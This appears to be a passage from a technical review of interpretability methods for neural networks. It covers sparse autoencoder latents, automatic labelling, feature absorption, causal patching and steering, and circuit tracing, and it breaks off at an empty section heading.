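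Control tasks are most convincing when they target a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes on states from a model's written-out reasoning to predict whether patching with a given state would succeed. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among the states at each position. All 50 probes at the main layers had a higher AUROC than the shuffled control, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they used information other than position.

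### Automatic labelling

For a dictionary with thousands or millions of latents, researchers usually start from the latents instead and have a language model propose a concept for each one.

Researchers first run the network on a large body of text and collect the excerpts on which a unit is most active. A language model then reads these excerpts and describes what they have in common. In an example from the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), the excerpts mention strong childhood memories, an appreciation of science and the rewards of a career, and the description is "Personal experiences or opinions". Finally, a language model receives the description and new text, but not the activations, and predicts when the unit is active.

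In the original version of this test (Bills et al., 2023), the second model predicted an activation for every token on a scale from 0 to 10, and the score was the correlation between the predicted and real activations. Feldhus and Kopf report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored 0.8 or more. A low score may mean that the neuron is polysemantic, that the description is poor or that the second model predicted badly from a good description. High scores are ambiguous too, because the second model may correctly predict patterns that the description doesn't contain. Many researchers now use detection and fuzzing, which are yes/no tests that need less compute. Quirke and colleagues used them to compare binary and continuous latents.

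These tests use the concept to predict the unit, rather than the reverse. This makes no difference to the basic condition, because if the concept carries information about the unit, the unit also carries information about the concept. But the scores depend on how the researchers choose the test examples. Suppose a latent is active on 1 in 1,000 tokens, and the second model, given the latent's description, labels 90% of the active tokens and 1% of the others as "active". In a test with equal numbers of both, precision is 99% and F1 is 0.94. In ordinary text, precision is 8% and F1 is 0.15, as in the table for rare concepts. Balanced tests are useful for comparing descriptions, but they do not measure how often a description would be right in practice.

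Examples can also fit several concepts, as with the unit that could stand for either "dog" or "fluffy". Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, suggests combining several methods and using synthetic datasets, which could include fluffy things that are not dogs.

### Good labels for untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so its units should be a useful baseline for any test of learned features. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this comparison in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on three kinds of untrained ones. The first was the model before training. The second had all its weights replaced with random numbers with the same mean and variance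 as the trained weights. The third was similar but kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the start of the computation.

They also needed a case in which labelling should fail, so they gave the trained model a new random vector for every token. As a result, even two occurrences of the same word had nothing in common.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 latents from each SAE and used Llama 3.1 70B to describe and score them. In the largest model, the AUROC curves for the trained and untrained networks overlapped, while the scores for the fresh random vectors were close to chance. Trained and untrained networks were easier to tell apart in small models. This fits an earlier finding by Bricken and colleagues that labelling scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

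The latents explain how this is possible. In the untrained networks, many respond to a single word. One is active on "trainers", another on "papers" and another on "small". Random weights do not erase the identity of a word, because they apply the same transformation each time the word appears. If a state is a sum of a few directions, multiplying it by a weight matrix $W$ gives

$$W\sum_i z_i d_i = \sum_i z_i\,(W d_i)$$

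The directions change but the strengths $z_i$ do not, so an SAE can still find them. Heap and colleagues also saw signs in toy models that random networks make activations sparser. They leave open which effect matters more.

A latent for "papers" in a random network is predictive of the word "papers", so its description is correct and its high test score is justified. But it would be wrong to infer that training created the latent or that the network does anything useful with it, since an untrained network predicts text very badly.

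Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Entropy is 0 bits for a latent that is active on only one token and 3 bits for a latent whose activity is divided equally among eight. In the trained models, entropy increased in later layers, and some latents had both high entropy and good descriptions, whereas latents in the untrained models mostly stayed tied to one or a few tokens. So a good description is better evidence of learning when the latent responds to many different words than when it responds to one. The study covers a single family of models, and its results may not extend to other kinds of data. Heap and colleagues cite work on chess games in which SAEs recovered much more structure from trained networks than from random ones.

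In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the SAE instead. Their main tests used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries of 73,728 latents. One version had fixed random decoder directions. Another had a fixed random encoder, so training could only adjust each latent's threshold and decoder direction. In a third, training could move the decoder directions, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random starting point. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for automatic labelling, compared with 0.90 for normal ones. They scored 0.69, compared with 0.72, when a classifier had to recognise concepts such as sentiment from a few latents.

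The version with movable directions is less random than it sounds, because a direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature at right angles to that starting point. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, two random directions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 is a strong match. Good results for this version may mean that small adjustments are enough to learn real features. The results for the versions with fixed directions are harder to dismiss. Together with the results on untrained networks, they show that a high average labelling score is weak evidence that an SAE has found the units the network uses to compute.

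### Absorption

Even a latent with an accurate description can be inactive when its concept is present. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) describe one such failure in *A is for Absorption*, which studies spelling because the first letter of a word is easy to verify. In an SAE for layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, latent 6510 appears to stand for "starts with S". It has an F1 score of 0.81 and is active on most words that begin with S, but not on "short". The layer still contains the information, since the model can spell "short" and a linear probe finds the first letter in the layer's activations.

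Another latent, 1085, is active on forms of the word "short". The component of its direction along the probe's "starts with S" direction is only about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 is about five times as active on "short" as latent 6510 is on other words, so it contributes roughly the same amount of "starts with S" to the layer. When Chanin and colleagues ablated latent 1085, the model's preference for the correct letter fell sharply. The ablation had no significant effect if they first removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, which shows that the latent for "short" had absorbed the first-letter information.

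This happens because SAE training rewards sparsity. In a toy example, Chanin and colleagues made one feature, "parent", present in 25% of inputs and another, "child", present in 5%, but only when the parent was present too. The SAE learned one latent that was active for the parent without the child, and a second that was active for the child and had a direction that combined both features. This reconstructs the inputs as well as having a separate latent for each feature, but it lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25. The first latent's direction matches the parent feature exactly, and its precision for that feature is perfect, but its recall is only 80%. When the two features occurred independently, the SAE recovered both.

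Absorption differs from feature splitting, in which several latents share a concept in a recognisable way. For example, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a lower-case "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Treating the concept as present when either latent is on solves that problem. With absorption, the words a latent misses look arbitrary, and a complete detector for "starts with S" might need a separate latent for each of them.

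To measure how common absorption is, Chanin and colleagues looked for words whose first letter the probe identified correctly but for which none of the main latents for that letter activated. They counted a case only if another latent pointed partly in the probe's direction and ablating it had a much larger effect than ablating any other. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones, and was more frequent in wider and sparser dictionaries. The measure probably underestimates absorption because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed information or the main latent is only weakly active. It also doesn't work after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has moved the information to a later token.

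Changing the sparsity of the SAE does not remove the problem. As on artificial data, sparser SAEs tended to have higher precision and lower recall, and none matched the F1 score of the linear probes. This matters most when researchers treat an inactive unit as evidence that a concept is absent. Someone who uses a deception latent to monitor a model needs to know how often deception occurs while the latent is inactive, and they cannot learn this from the examples that activate it most.

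Later work still treats absorption as an open problem. Barez and colleagues list it among the main failure modes of SAEs, along with dead latents, duplicate latents and latents that change from one training run to the next. Korznikov and colleagues found a more basic failure, in which many features have no matching latent. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, some much rarer than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent ones, so a rare concept may have no predictive latent even if the layer represents it.

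### Information that the network does not use

If a unit predicts a concept on new inputs and does better than suitable controls, the network contains information about the concept where the unit is. Such a test can show, for example, which layers of a model contain information about the first letter of a word. Barez and colleagues say the probing studies of 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of such information, but they caution that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from its presence.

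The network may not use the information. Suppose that, in the model that names red and blue eggs and cubes, every weight from the colour coordinate to the next layer were zero. The coordinate would still predict the colour of every object perfectly, but changing it would not affect the output.

Activations can also predict a model's own output without contributing to it. Joshi and colleagues consider a layer whose activations accurately predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer might represent some other concept that influences both these activations and the refusal. According to Joshi and colleagues, accurate prediction therefore shows that refusal can be decoded from the layer, but not that the layer computes it. They place this kind of evidence on the lowest rung of a ladder of causal claims, along with automatic labelling scores. They also note that researchers have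 found highly accurate linear probes whose directions did not reliably change the model's behaviour when used for steering.

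## The second requirement: a feature must be causally effective

Requiring a feature to be causally effective excludes units whose information the network does not use. A unit $u$ with a stated concept $C$ is causally effective if setting its activation changes the output,

$$P(y \mid do(a_u := c)) \neq P(y)$$

and if the change is of the kind that $C$ implies. Here $y$ is the output, $c$ is the value the experimenter chooses, and $P(y)$ is the distribution of outputs on the same inputs without the intervention.

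The model in the earlier example refuses 40 of 50 harmful prompts and answers all 50 harmless ones. Unit $u$ is on for exactly the 50 harmful prompts, and unit $w$ is on for exactly the 40 that the model refuses. Suppose that later layers do not use $u$ and that $w$ alone triggers the refusal.

| Share of prompts refused | Unit $u$ | Unit $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| When the unit happens to be on | 80% | 100% |
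| When an experimenter turns it on for all prompts | 40% | 100% |
| When an experimenter turns it off for all prompts | 40% | 0% |

Turning $u$ on during a harmless prompt produces no refusal, even though $u$ looks important from observation alone. Turning it on doesn't supply whatever normally activates $w$.

The inequality by itself is a weak condition. Almost any unit with nonzero outgoing weights shifts the output probabilities slightly, and a huge activation can turn the output into nonsense. Nonsense contains no refusals, so an experimenter who only counted refusals might conclude that the unit controls them. The change in output must therefore also fit the concept. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) illustrates this with a map of Toronto. Someone who can only use the map to soak up spilled milk is using the map, but not its information about streets. An experimenter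 can partly check for this problem by making an equally large change along a random direction and seeing whether it has the same effect.

### What each kind of evidence supports

The computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes three levels of causal questions, and evidence at one level is not enough to answer questions at the next. Joshi and colleagues apply these levels to interpretability.

The lowest level is association. In their example, a linear probe on layer 12 of a model classifies new texts as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. This shows only that sentiment can be decoded from the layer, and their refusal example has the same limitation.

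The next level is intervention. A researcher could move the layer's state along the sentiment probe's direction and check whether the model's continuations became more positive. A clear increase would show that the intervention changes the sentiment of the output on the prompts tested, but not that the model normally controls sentiment this way or that the intervention would work on other kinds of text. Joshi and colleagues add that a direction used for steering may combine several concepts, so its effect on the output is weak evidence about what it represents.

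The highest level concerns what would have happened in a particular case, such as whether the model, having called a review positive, would have called it negative if the sentiment activation had been lower. Joshi and colleagues describe how to answer such questions, using the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". To find out what it would have written if layer 5 had been in the state it has for "The Colosseum is in", one infers from the original run what else determined the answer, changes layer 5, and computes the new answer with those other factors held fixed. In their view, ordinary activation patching only does the second step, changing layer 5.

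That seems too strict for claims about individual activations. Mueller (2024) points out in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that a neural network is a complete causal graph of how an input becomes an output. An experimenter can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed and everything before it identical, so there are no hidden factors to infer. The difficulty returns for claims about concepts. If the model had taken the review to be negative, many other activations would presumably have been different too, and changing one activation doesn't show which others those would be.

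Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims from 50 papers with the evidence behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method established. The figure is approximate because language models classified the claims. Joshi and colleagues attribute the pattern to unsettled terminology, not unreliable findings.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether a unit is necessary for a behaviour, while patching and steering can test whether it is sufficient. Necessity and sufficiency both come in degrees. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) measured both for whole dictionaries of features in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Their metric was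 the model's score for "Mary" minus its score for "John", which averaged about 3.3.

To test sufficiency, they replaced the activations $a$ of a group of attention heads with the dictionary's reconstruction $\hat{a}$. If $L$ is the normal average of the yardstick and $L_{\hat{a}}$ is the average with the reconstruction, the sufficiency score is $L_{\hat{a}}/L$. To test necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept the average activation $\bar{a}$ plus whatever the dictionary had missed, which is $\bar{a} + (a - \hat{a})$. They compared the result, $L_{\text{rest}}$, with that of an ordinary mean ablation, $L_{\bar{a}}$:

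$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{|L_{\text{rest}} - L_{\bar{a}}|}{|L - L_{\bar{a}}|}$$

Suppose mean ablation lowered the metric from 3.3 to 0.3, and removing the reconstruction lowered it to 0.6. The necessity score would be $1 - (0.6 - 0.3)/(3.3 - 0.3) = 0.9$, so the part of the activation left after removing the reconstruction would preserve only a tenth of what is lost under mean ablation.

Makelov and colleagues built a dictionary from labelled sentences as a standard of comparison. The vector for "the recipient is Mary" was the average activation on such sentences minus the average on all sentences. Each vector was either present at a fixed strength or absent, because they expected the features for this task to behave as "binary, on/off switches". The reconstructions were sufficient and necessary for the task, so an on/off description worked well in this case.

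### Redundant units and indirect effects

A unit can contribute to a behaviour without being necessary for it. Suppose an output is on whenever $a$ or $b$ is on, and both are on. Ablating $a$ changes nothing because $b$ is still on, and ablating $b$ changes nothing because $a$ is. An experimenter who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters. An "and" gate has the opposite problem:

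| Gate | One input turned off while both are on | One input turned on while both are off |
|---|---|---|
| "a or b" | Output stays on | Output turns on |
| "a and b" | Output turns off | Output stays off |

Ablation therefore finds the inputs of the "and" gate but misses those of the "or" gate, while a sufficiency test does the reverse. Mueller argues that methods based on counterfactual interventions systematically miss causes when any one of several could produce the effect alone. The network that completes the sentence about Mary and John appears to have such redundancy. An earlier map of its attention heads, which Makelov and colleagues reproduce, contains three heads that copy the missing name to the output and eight "backup" heads for the same job.

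One fix is to run both tests, as Heimersheim and Nanda recommend and Joshi and colleagues endorse. Another is to ablate the redundant units together, but a dictionary of 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, and testing only pairs would still miss a set of three redundant units. Experimenters can narrow the search by using prediction to find units that track the same concept, since these are the obvious candidates for joint ablation.

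The result also depends on which outcome the experimenter measures. Mueller uses the example of a hiker who sees a boulder rolling towards her, ducks and survives. She ducked because of the boulder and survived because she ducked, but the boulder did not cause her survival, since she would have lived without it. Similarly, a unit may affect a later unit that affects the output, yet have no overall effect on the output.

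Mueller found a practical consequence in the small language model Pythia 70M. Earlier work had identified a latent that promotes the next item in a numbered list, but had found no units that feed into it, because the method kept only units that affect the final output. Mueller instead measured effects on the latent's own activation and found a chain from latents for particular numbers, through latents for sequences of numbers, to latents for increasing sequences. The method also found latents for a citation format that was probably common in the dataset and has little to do with counting. Measuring effects on intermediate units finds more of the computation, but it also adds units that explain little about the behaviour of interest.

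### Interventions that create the effect they measure

An intervention can also produce an effect that never occurs in normal operation. Mueller considers zero ablation justified only for units that normally rest at zero, such as SAE latents. But replacing a unit's activation with its mean can be just as artificial. A unit that is at 0 half of the time and at 1 the rest has a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes. Similarly, if the seven days of the week are represented as evenly spaced points on a circle, their mean is the centre, which corresponds to no day.

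Makelov and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging only over sentences from their task. The mean then keeps what these sentences share, such as their grammar, and mainly loses information about the names. Patching in an activation from a real input also helps, but it can still mislead when the experimenter patches only one direction of a layer's state.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes two kinds of direction in an MLP's activations. Causally disconnected directions vary with the input but have no effect on the MLP's output, because the output weights cancel them. Dormant directions would affect the output but barely vary on the inputs in question. The paper shows that patching along a mixture of the two can turn variation in the disconnected direction into movement along the dormant one, which changes the output.

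A layer with two coordinates is enough to see this. The first coordinate is disconnected and equals 1 on input A and −1 on input B. The second is dormant and equals 0 on both. The next layer computes 5 times the second coordinate, so its output is 0 on both inputs. Now take the direction $v = (0.71, 0.71)$, which has an activation of 0.71 on A and −0.71 on B. Patching B's activation along $v$ into the run on A gives

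$$(1, 0) + (-0.71 - 0.71) \times (0.71, 0.71) \approx (0, -1)$$

The output is now −5. If the experimenter had replaced the entire state with B's state, (−1, 0), the output would have stayed at 0.

The direction $v$ only appears to meet both requirements. It predicts which input is present, and patching it changes the output, but the half of $v$ that predicts the input has no effect on the output. The change comes from the other half, which carries no information about the input. Checking that the patched state has a normal size doesn't reveal the problem because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out, an edit along one direction is never larger than the full difference between the two states. In the example, the edit has length 1.41 and the full difference has length 2.

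The same thing happens in real networks. *Whose Effect Is It?* cites a case from the task with Mary and John where patching one direction in an MLP lowered the metric by 46.7%, while patching the whole MLP did not lower it (the figure was −8%). Comparing the two effects is therefore a useful check, but it doesn't settle every case, because a direction that the earlier researchers considered genuine also had a larger effect than patching the whole state at the same place. Another check is to patch the disconnected and dormant parts separately. In the two-coordinate example, neither patch changes the output.

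Wu and colleagues replied that effects of this kind can still be meaningful. That is reasonable if the aim is to control the model, since the intervention changes the output. It is less convincing if the aim is to explain what the model does when nobody intervenes, because the dormant direction plays no part in that.

### A test on robots

Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026), in *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, used interventions to distinguish between two things that the same activations could represent. They studied vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. They recorded a model's activations during one task and injected them while the model was processing a different scene and instruction. The robot should look for the soup in the new scene if the activations represent "pick up the soup", and repeat the old movement if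 they represent a path through space.

The model π0.5 repeated the old movement in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes. The rate was 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. On a physical arm, injection made the robot switch to the injected task in 26 of 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another. It never switched without injection or when the researchers used a random direction. When they moved the object by 10 to 15 centimetres, the arm still went to the recorded position in all 50 trials and picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air.

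If the object stays in place, both labels predict the same movement, so the intervention succeeds under either one. If the object is moved, the labels predict different movements, and the result favours the path label. The 99.6% is less surprising than it sounds, because in the simulated test Grant and colleagues overwrote two late layers at all 50 positions that carry the planned movement, and replacing that much of the state so close to the output largely determines the output. In SmolVLA, information from the images keeps entering between layers, which probably explains why the injected activations had less control.

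The study also shows that causal effectiveness depends on the task. Linear probes could decode the instruction from the models' states. When the instruction was left empty, the success rate of OpenVLA-OFT fell only from 99.2% to 96.0% on one set of tasks, but from 98.8% to 12.0% on another set, in which the scene does not reveal the goal. Since removing the whole instruction makes so little difference on the first set, no direction that carries the instruction can have much effect there. A researcher who tested only those tasks might wrongly conclude that the model never uses the instruction.

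A reconstruction can explain most of the variance in a model's activations and still fail to preserve its behavior. Grant and colleagues averaged π0.5's activations over the 50 movement positions and passed them through an SAE, whose reconstruction explained more than 95% of the variance. Writing that reconstruction back into the model cut the success rate from 89.9% to 3.3%, because the averaging had removed the differences between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task.

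### Latents that track the input and latents that drive the output

Prediction and causal effect can occur in any combination:

| | Causally effective | Not causally effective |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictive** | The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet | The instruction in OpenVLA-OFT, on tasks where the scene reveals the goal |
| **Not predictive** | The dormant part of a misleading MLP direction | A random direction in the robot arm's model |

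In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) looked for a similar division among the latents of Gemma 2, using 100 random latents from each layer of the 2B and 9B models. They multiplied each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final state into token scores, and used the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the latent's label.

The input score is the share of the tokens that activate the latent most strongly that also appear in its label. For the output score, they gave the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and raised the latent by ten times the largest activation in the layer. They then took the label token that the model ranked highest. If $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

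$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

For any token near the top, the rank term is close to 1, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the middle both scores were low. Few latents scored high on both. For example, latent 9508 in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Latent 8827 in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at moderate strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair, while a higher strength made the model repeat "hair".

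These scores do not quite measure whether a latent is predictive or causally effective. When Arad and colleagues strongly amplified the "primary" latent, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". We would expect this from a latent that represents the word just read. Its low output score only means that it does not make the model write "primary". The "hair" latent's input score of 0 means that it is most active on words outside its label, but it might still predict that "hair" is about to appear. So whether an effect fits a concept depends on whether the concept belongs to the text the model has read or the text it is about to write.

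Selecting latents with high output scores improved steering. Short generated texts contained an average of about 0.5 to 0.6 label tokens across all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 across latents with an output score of at least 0.9. Selecting the same number of latents at random brought no significant improvement. Some of the gain is expected, because the output score and the measure of success both count tokens from the same label.

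*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for steering methods, provides a more independent test. It rates whether a text contains the intended concept, whether it is fluent and whether it follows the instruction, and combines the ratings into a score with a maximum of 2. In the original comparison, SAE latents did worse than much simpler methods. Arad and colleagues repeated the test on Gemma 2 9B with their own selection of latents:

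| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1, which learns a direction from examples | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference between two average states | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE latents, as reported by *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, repeated by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
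| SAE latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their results with the scores in *AxBench*. When they repeated the test without filtering, their scores were already higher than those in *AxBench*, which they suggest may be due to different instructions or an unstable automatic rater. Compared with these unfiltered scores, selecting latents improved the score by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered averages also leave out concepts whose latents scored poorly, whereas the averages for the other methods include every concept. The results therefore show that choosing latents by their effect helps, but they are weaker evidence that SAEs match methods trained on labelled examples.

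Later work supports the narrower conclusion. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found across several tasks and steering methods that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, came close to the LoRA score on *AxBench* by using supervision to select and label latents. They also report that the parts of their method based only on interpretability found latents that were surprisingly effective at producing the labelled concept. A good label can therefore help to find a causally effective latent, but it doesn't guarantee one.

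### Information, use and error

Philosophers have proposed similar requirements for when an internal state counts as a representation. Harding (2023) gives three criteria in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*. The activations must carry information about a property, the system must use that information to perform a task, and the activations must be able, at least in principle, to misrepresent the property. The first criterion corresponds to being predictive and the second to being causally effective, while the third is an additional requirement.

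Yetman accepts versions of the first two criteria but rejects the third, misrepresentation, as unnecessary. Harding includes it because representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman replies that success and failure depend on how the system uses a representation as well as on its accuracy. A traveller with an accurate map will consistently fail if they always hold the compass the wrong way round, and a map of Toronto that is correct only about the highways works perfectly for someone who only drives on highways.

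He also objects that Harding ties representation to a particular task. Someone with a map of Toronto can find the way between any two points in the city, and the explanation should be the same each time. His own account therefore requires a state to support behaviour that still works when conditions change slightly. In the robot experiments, a state that appeared to represent an object stopped guiding the arm to it after the object moved a few centimetres.

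Yetman's examples show that accuracy and success don't always occur together, but Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible. That requirement still helps with choosing a label. Suppose a unit for harmful requests also turns on for "How do I kill a Python process?", and the model refuses to answer. This activation is a mistake if the unit represents harmful requests, but correct if it represents "harmful requests or mentions of killing". Under a label that lists everything that turns the unit on, no activation could be a mistake. The recorded activations and the effect on refusals are the same under the narrow and broad labels, so a researcher who wants to call the activation a mistake needs some other reason to prefer the narrower concept.

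## How features are combined into higher-level concepts

A label such as "harmful requests or mentions of killing" joins two concepts with "or". The network may also join them, for example by feeding two separate units into a third, or they may be joined only in the researcher's label. Researchers use "composition" for both cases and for adding directions, so a claim that a network "composes" a concept can mean three different things.

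### Computing, adding and labelling

In the plainest sense, a network composes a concept when it computes a later unit from earlier ones through its weights. The classic examples come from *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah and colleagues, which describes an image classifier that assembles circles from curves, dog heads from eyes, snouts, fur and tongues, and cars from wheels and windows. A simplified car detector might be

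$$c = \text{ReLU}(a_{\text{windows}} + a_{\text{body}} + a_{\text{wheels}} - 2)$$

If all three parts have an activation of 1, the output is 1, and removing the wheels reduces it to 0. If the network subtracted 1 instead of 2, the output would be 2 with all the parts and 1 without the wheels, so the detector would stay on. The weights therefore determine whether the detector requires all of the parts or only most of them, and an experimenter can check this by changing the parts' activations and measuring the detector's output. A combined feature does not have to keep its own neuron, since the classifier moves its car feature into superposition in later layers.

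Directions can also be added. Grindrod recounts a well-known result from 2013 about Word2vec, a small network that assigns a vector to each word:

$$\text{king} - \text{man} + \text{woman} \approx \text{queen}$$

The same pattern held for pairs such as "boy" and "girl". Anyone can add any two directions, including "cat" and "car", so the discovery is that this sum lands near "queen". That is a fact about where the network places its words. It does not show that the network ever performs this addition or that anything later depends on the result.

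Addition is also limited as a way of building concepts because it ignores order. If a state were just the sum of the directions for "John", "loves" and "Mary", it would be the same for "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". To distinguish these sentences, a network needs something more, such as separate directions for "John as the one who loves" and "John as the one who is loved".

Finally, a researcher can put several features under one label, such as "Texas". Any set of features can be grouped this way, and the grouping changes nothing in the network. But the researcher can then test whether the group affects the output in the way its label implies by changing all of its features at once.

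### Circuits made of latents

To find out which units a network computes a behaviour from, researchers look for a circuit, the subnetwork that accounts for that behaviour. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, built circuits out of SAE latents. An SAE never reconstructs a layer perfectly, so they wrote each state as the reconstruction plus an error:

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon$$

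This sum equals the original state exactly, so the model behaves as before, but each latent and each error term is now a separate node that an experimenter can change.

Patching every node separately would take one run of the model per node. Marks and colleagues therefore estimated the effects from slopes. If $m$ is the yardstick, such as the model's preference for "are" over "is", the simplest estimate of what happens when a node's activation changes from $a_{\text{clean}}$ to $a_{\text{patch}}$ is

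$$\text{effect} \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two ordinary runs and one backward pass, which computes all the slopes, are enough to estimate this for every node in the model.

The estimate is inaccurate when the slope changes between the two activation values. Suppose $m = \text{ReLU}(a - 1)$ and the activation goes from 0 to 3. The true effect is 2, but the slope at 0 is 0, so the estimate is also 0. Another version takes more compute and averages the slope over ten points between the two values. Here the slope is 1 at seven of the ten points, so the estimate is 0.7 × 3 = 2.1. Marks and colleagues used this version because the simple one underestimated effects in the earliest layers. They then kept the nodes whose average effect exceeded a threshold and estimated the strength of the connections between nodes in a similar way.

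They tested the method on the agreement of verbs with their subjects. Their measure of faithfulness compares the circuit $C$ with the full model $M$:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m(C)$ is the average value of the yardstick when every node outside the circuit is set to its mean, and $m(\varnothing)$ is the average when all nodes are. A score of 1 means the circuit performs as well as the full model. On sentences not used to find the circuits, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour in Pythia 70M and about 500 in Gemma 2 2B. Circuits made of neurons needed about 1,500 nodes in Pythia and 50,000 in Gemma to account for half.

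Part of this gap probably comes from counting any single coordinate of a layer's state as a neuron, which Arora and colleagues later found puts neurons at a disadvantage. The latent circuits also relied on the error terms, each of which is an entire vector with no interpretation. When Marks and colleagues removed the error terms in the residual stream, the model's performance collapsed, so some of the computation used information that the dictionaries had missed.

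In one case of composition by computation, the model has to choose between "has" and "have" after "The girls that the teacher sees". The nearest noun, "teacher", is singular, so the model must use the number of the earlier subject, "girls". In both models, some latents detected the subject's number and directly promoted matching verbs. Others detected the start and end of the relative clause, and the model used them to carry the subject's number past "teacher" to the end of the clause. The plural verb thus depends on combining "the subject is plural" with "the clause is over".

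However, these circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so the account of clause boundaries covers about a fifth of the behaviour. Marks and colleagues deliberately kept the circuits small, with 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma, because they had to label the nodes by hand. They also grouped dozens of latents under headings they added themselves, such as "noun number detectors".

Such labels can still be useful in an experiment. Marks and colleagues also trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses, using texts in which gender perfectly predicted the profession. When they ablated the latents that a person had judged irrelevant to the task, the classifier generalized better. The person's judgments must have matched, at least approximately, a real difference in how the classifier used the latents.

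### Dallas, Texas and Austin

When Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", it might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall the capital of Texas. Or it might have memorised a direct link between Dallas and Austin. The output is the same either way, so researchers have to look at the intermediate steps.

In 2025, Anthropic used attribution graphs to trace how features combine. *Circuit Tracing* describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* applies it to Claude 3.5 Haiku (Willison, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*). The method uses a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features each help to predict the outputs of several later layers. The graph's nodes are the features active on a particular prompt, and its edges show how much one feature contributes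 to another.

According to Grindrod, the graph for the Dallas prompt shows features for capitals and states becoming active, followed by features for Texas, which raise the probability of "Austin". The graph describes a transcoder's approximation of the model, so the researchers also needed to intervene on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California features instead, the model answered "Sacramento".

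This result is hard to explain if the model only uses a memorised link, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and such a link would still have led to "Austin". The new answer also combines the changed state with the unchanged request for a capital. But the researchers also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two steps. The swap therefore shows that the model can compute the answer from "Texas" and "capital", but it doesn't show that this is the only way the model gets there.

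"Texas" here is a label for a group of features. In one public graph of this prompt, the label "capital cities/say a capital city" covers four features, each in a different layer. A successful swap of such a group is evidence that its features together act as the label implies, but it does not show what each feature does. One might respond to Texan place names and another might promote words that follow "Texas".

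Some evidence suggests that the features that make up a concept are reusable, as the concept itself should be. Willison reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku used similar circuits for the same prompt in three languages. If the model had learned each answer as a separate phrase, we would expect the circuits to overlap much less.

### Neuron groups that share a core

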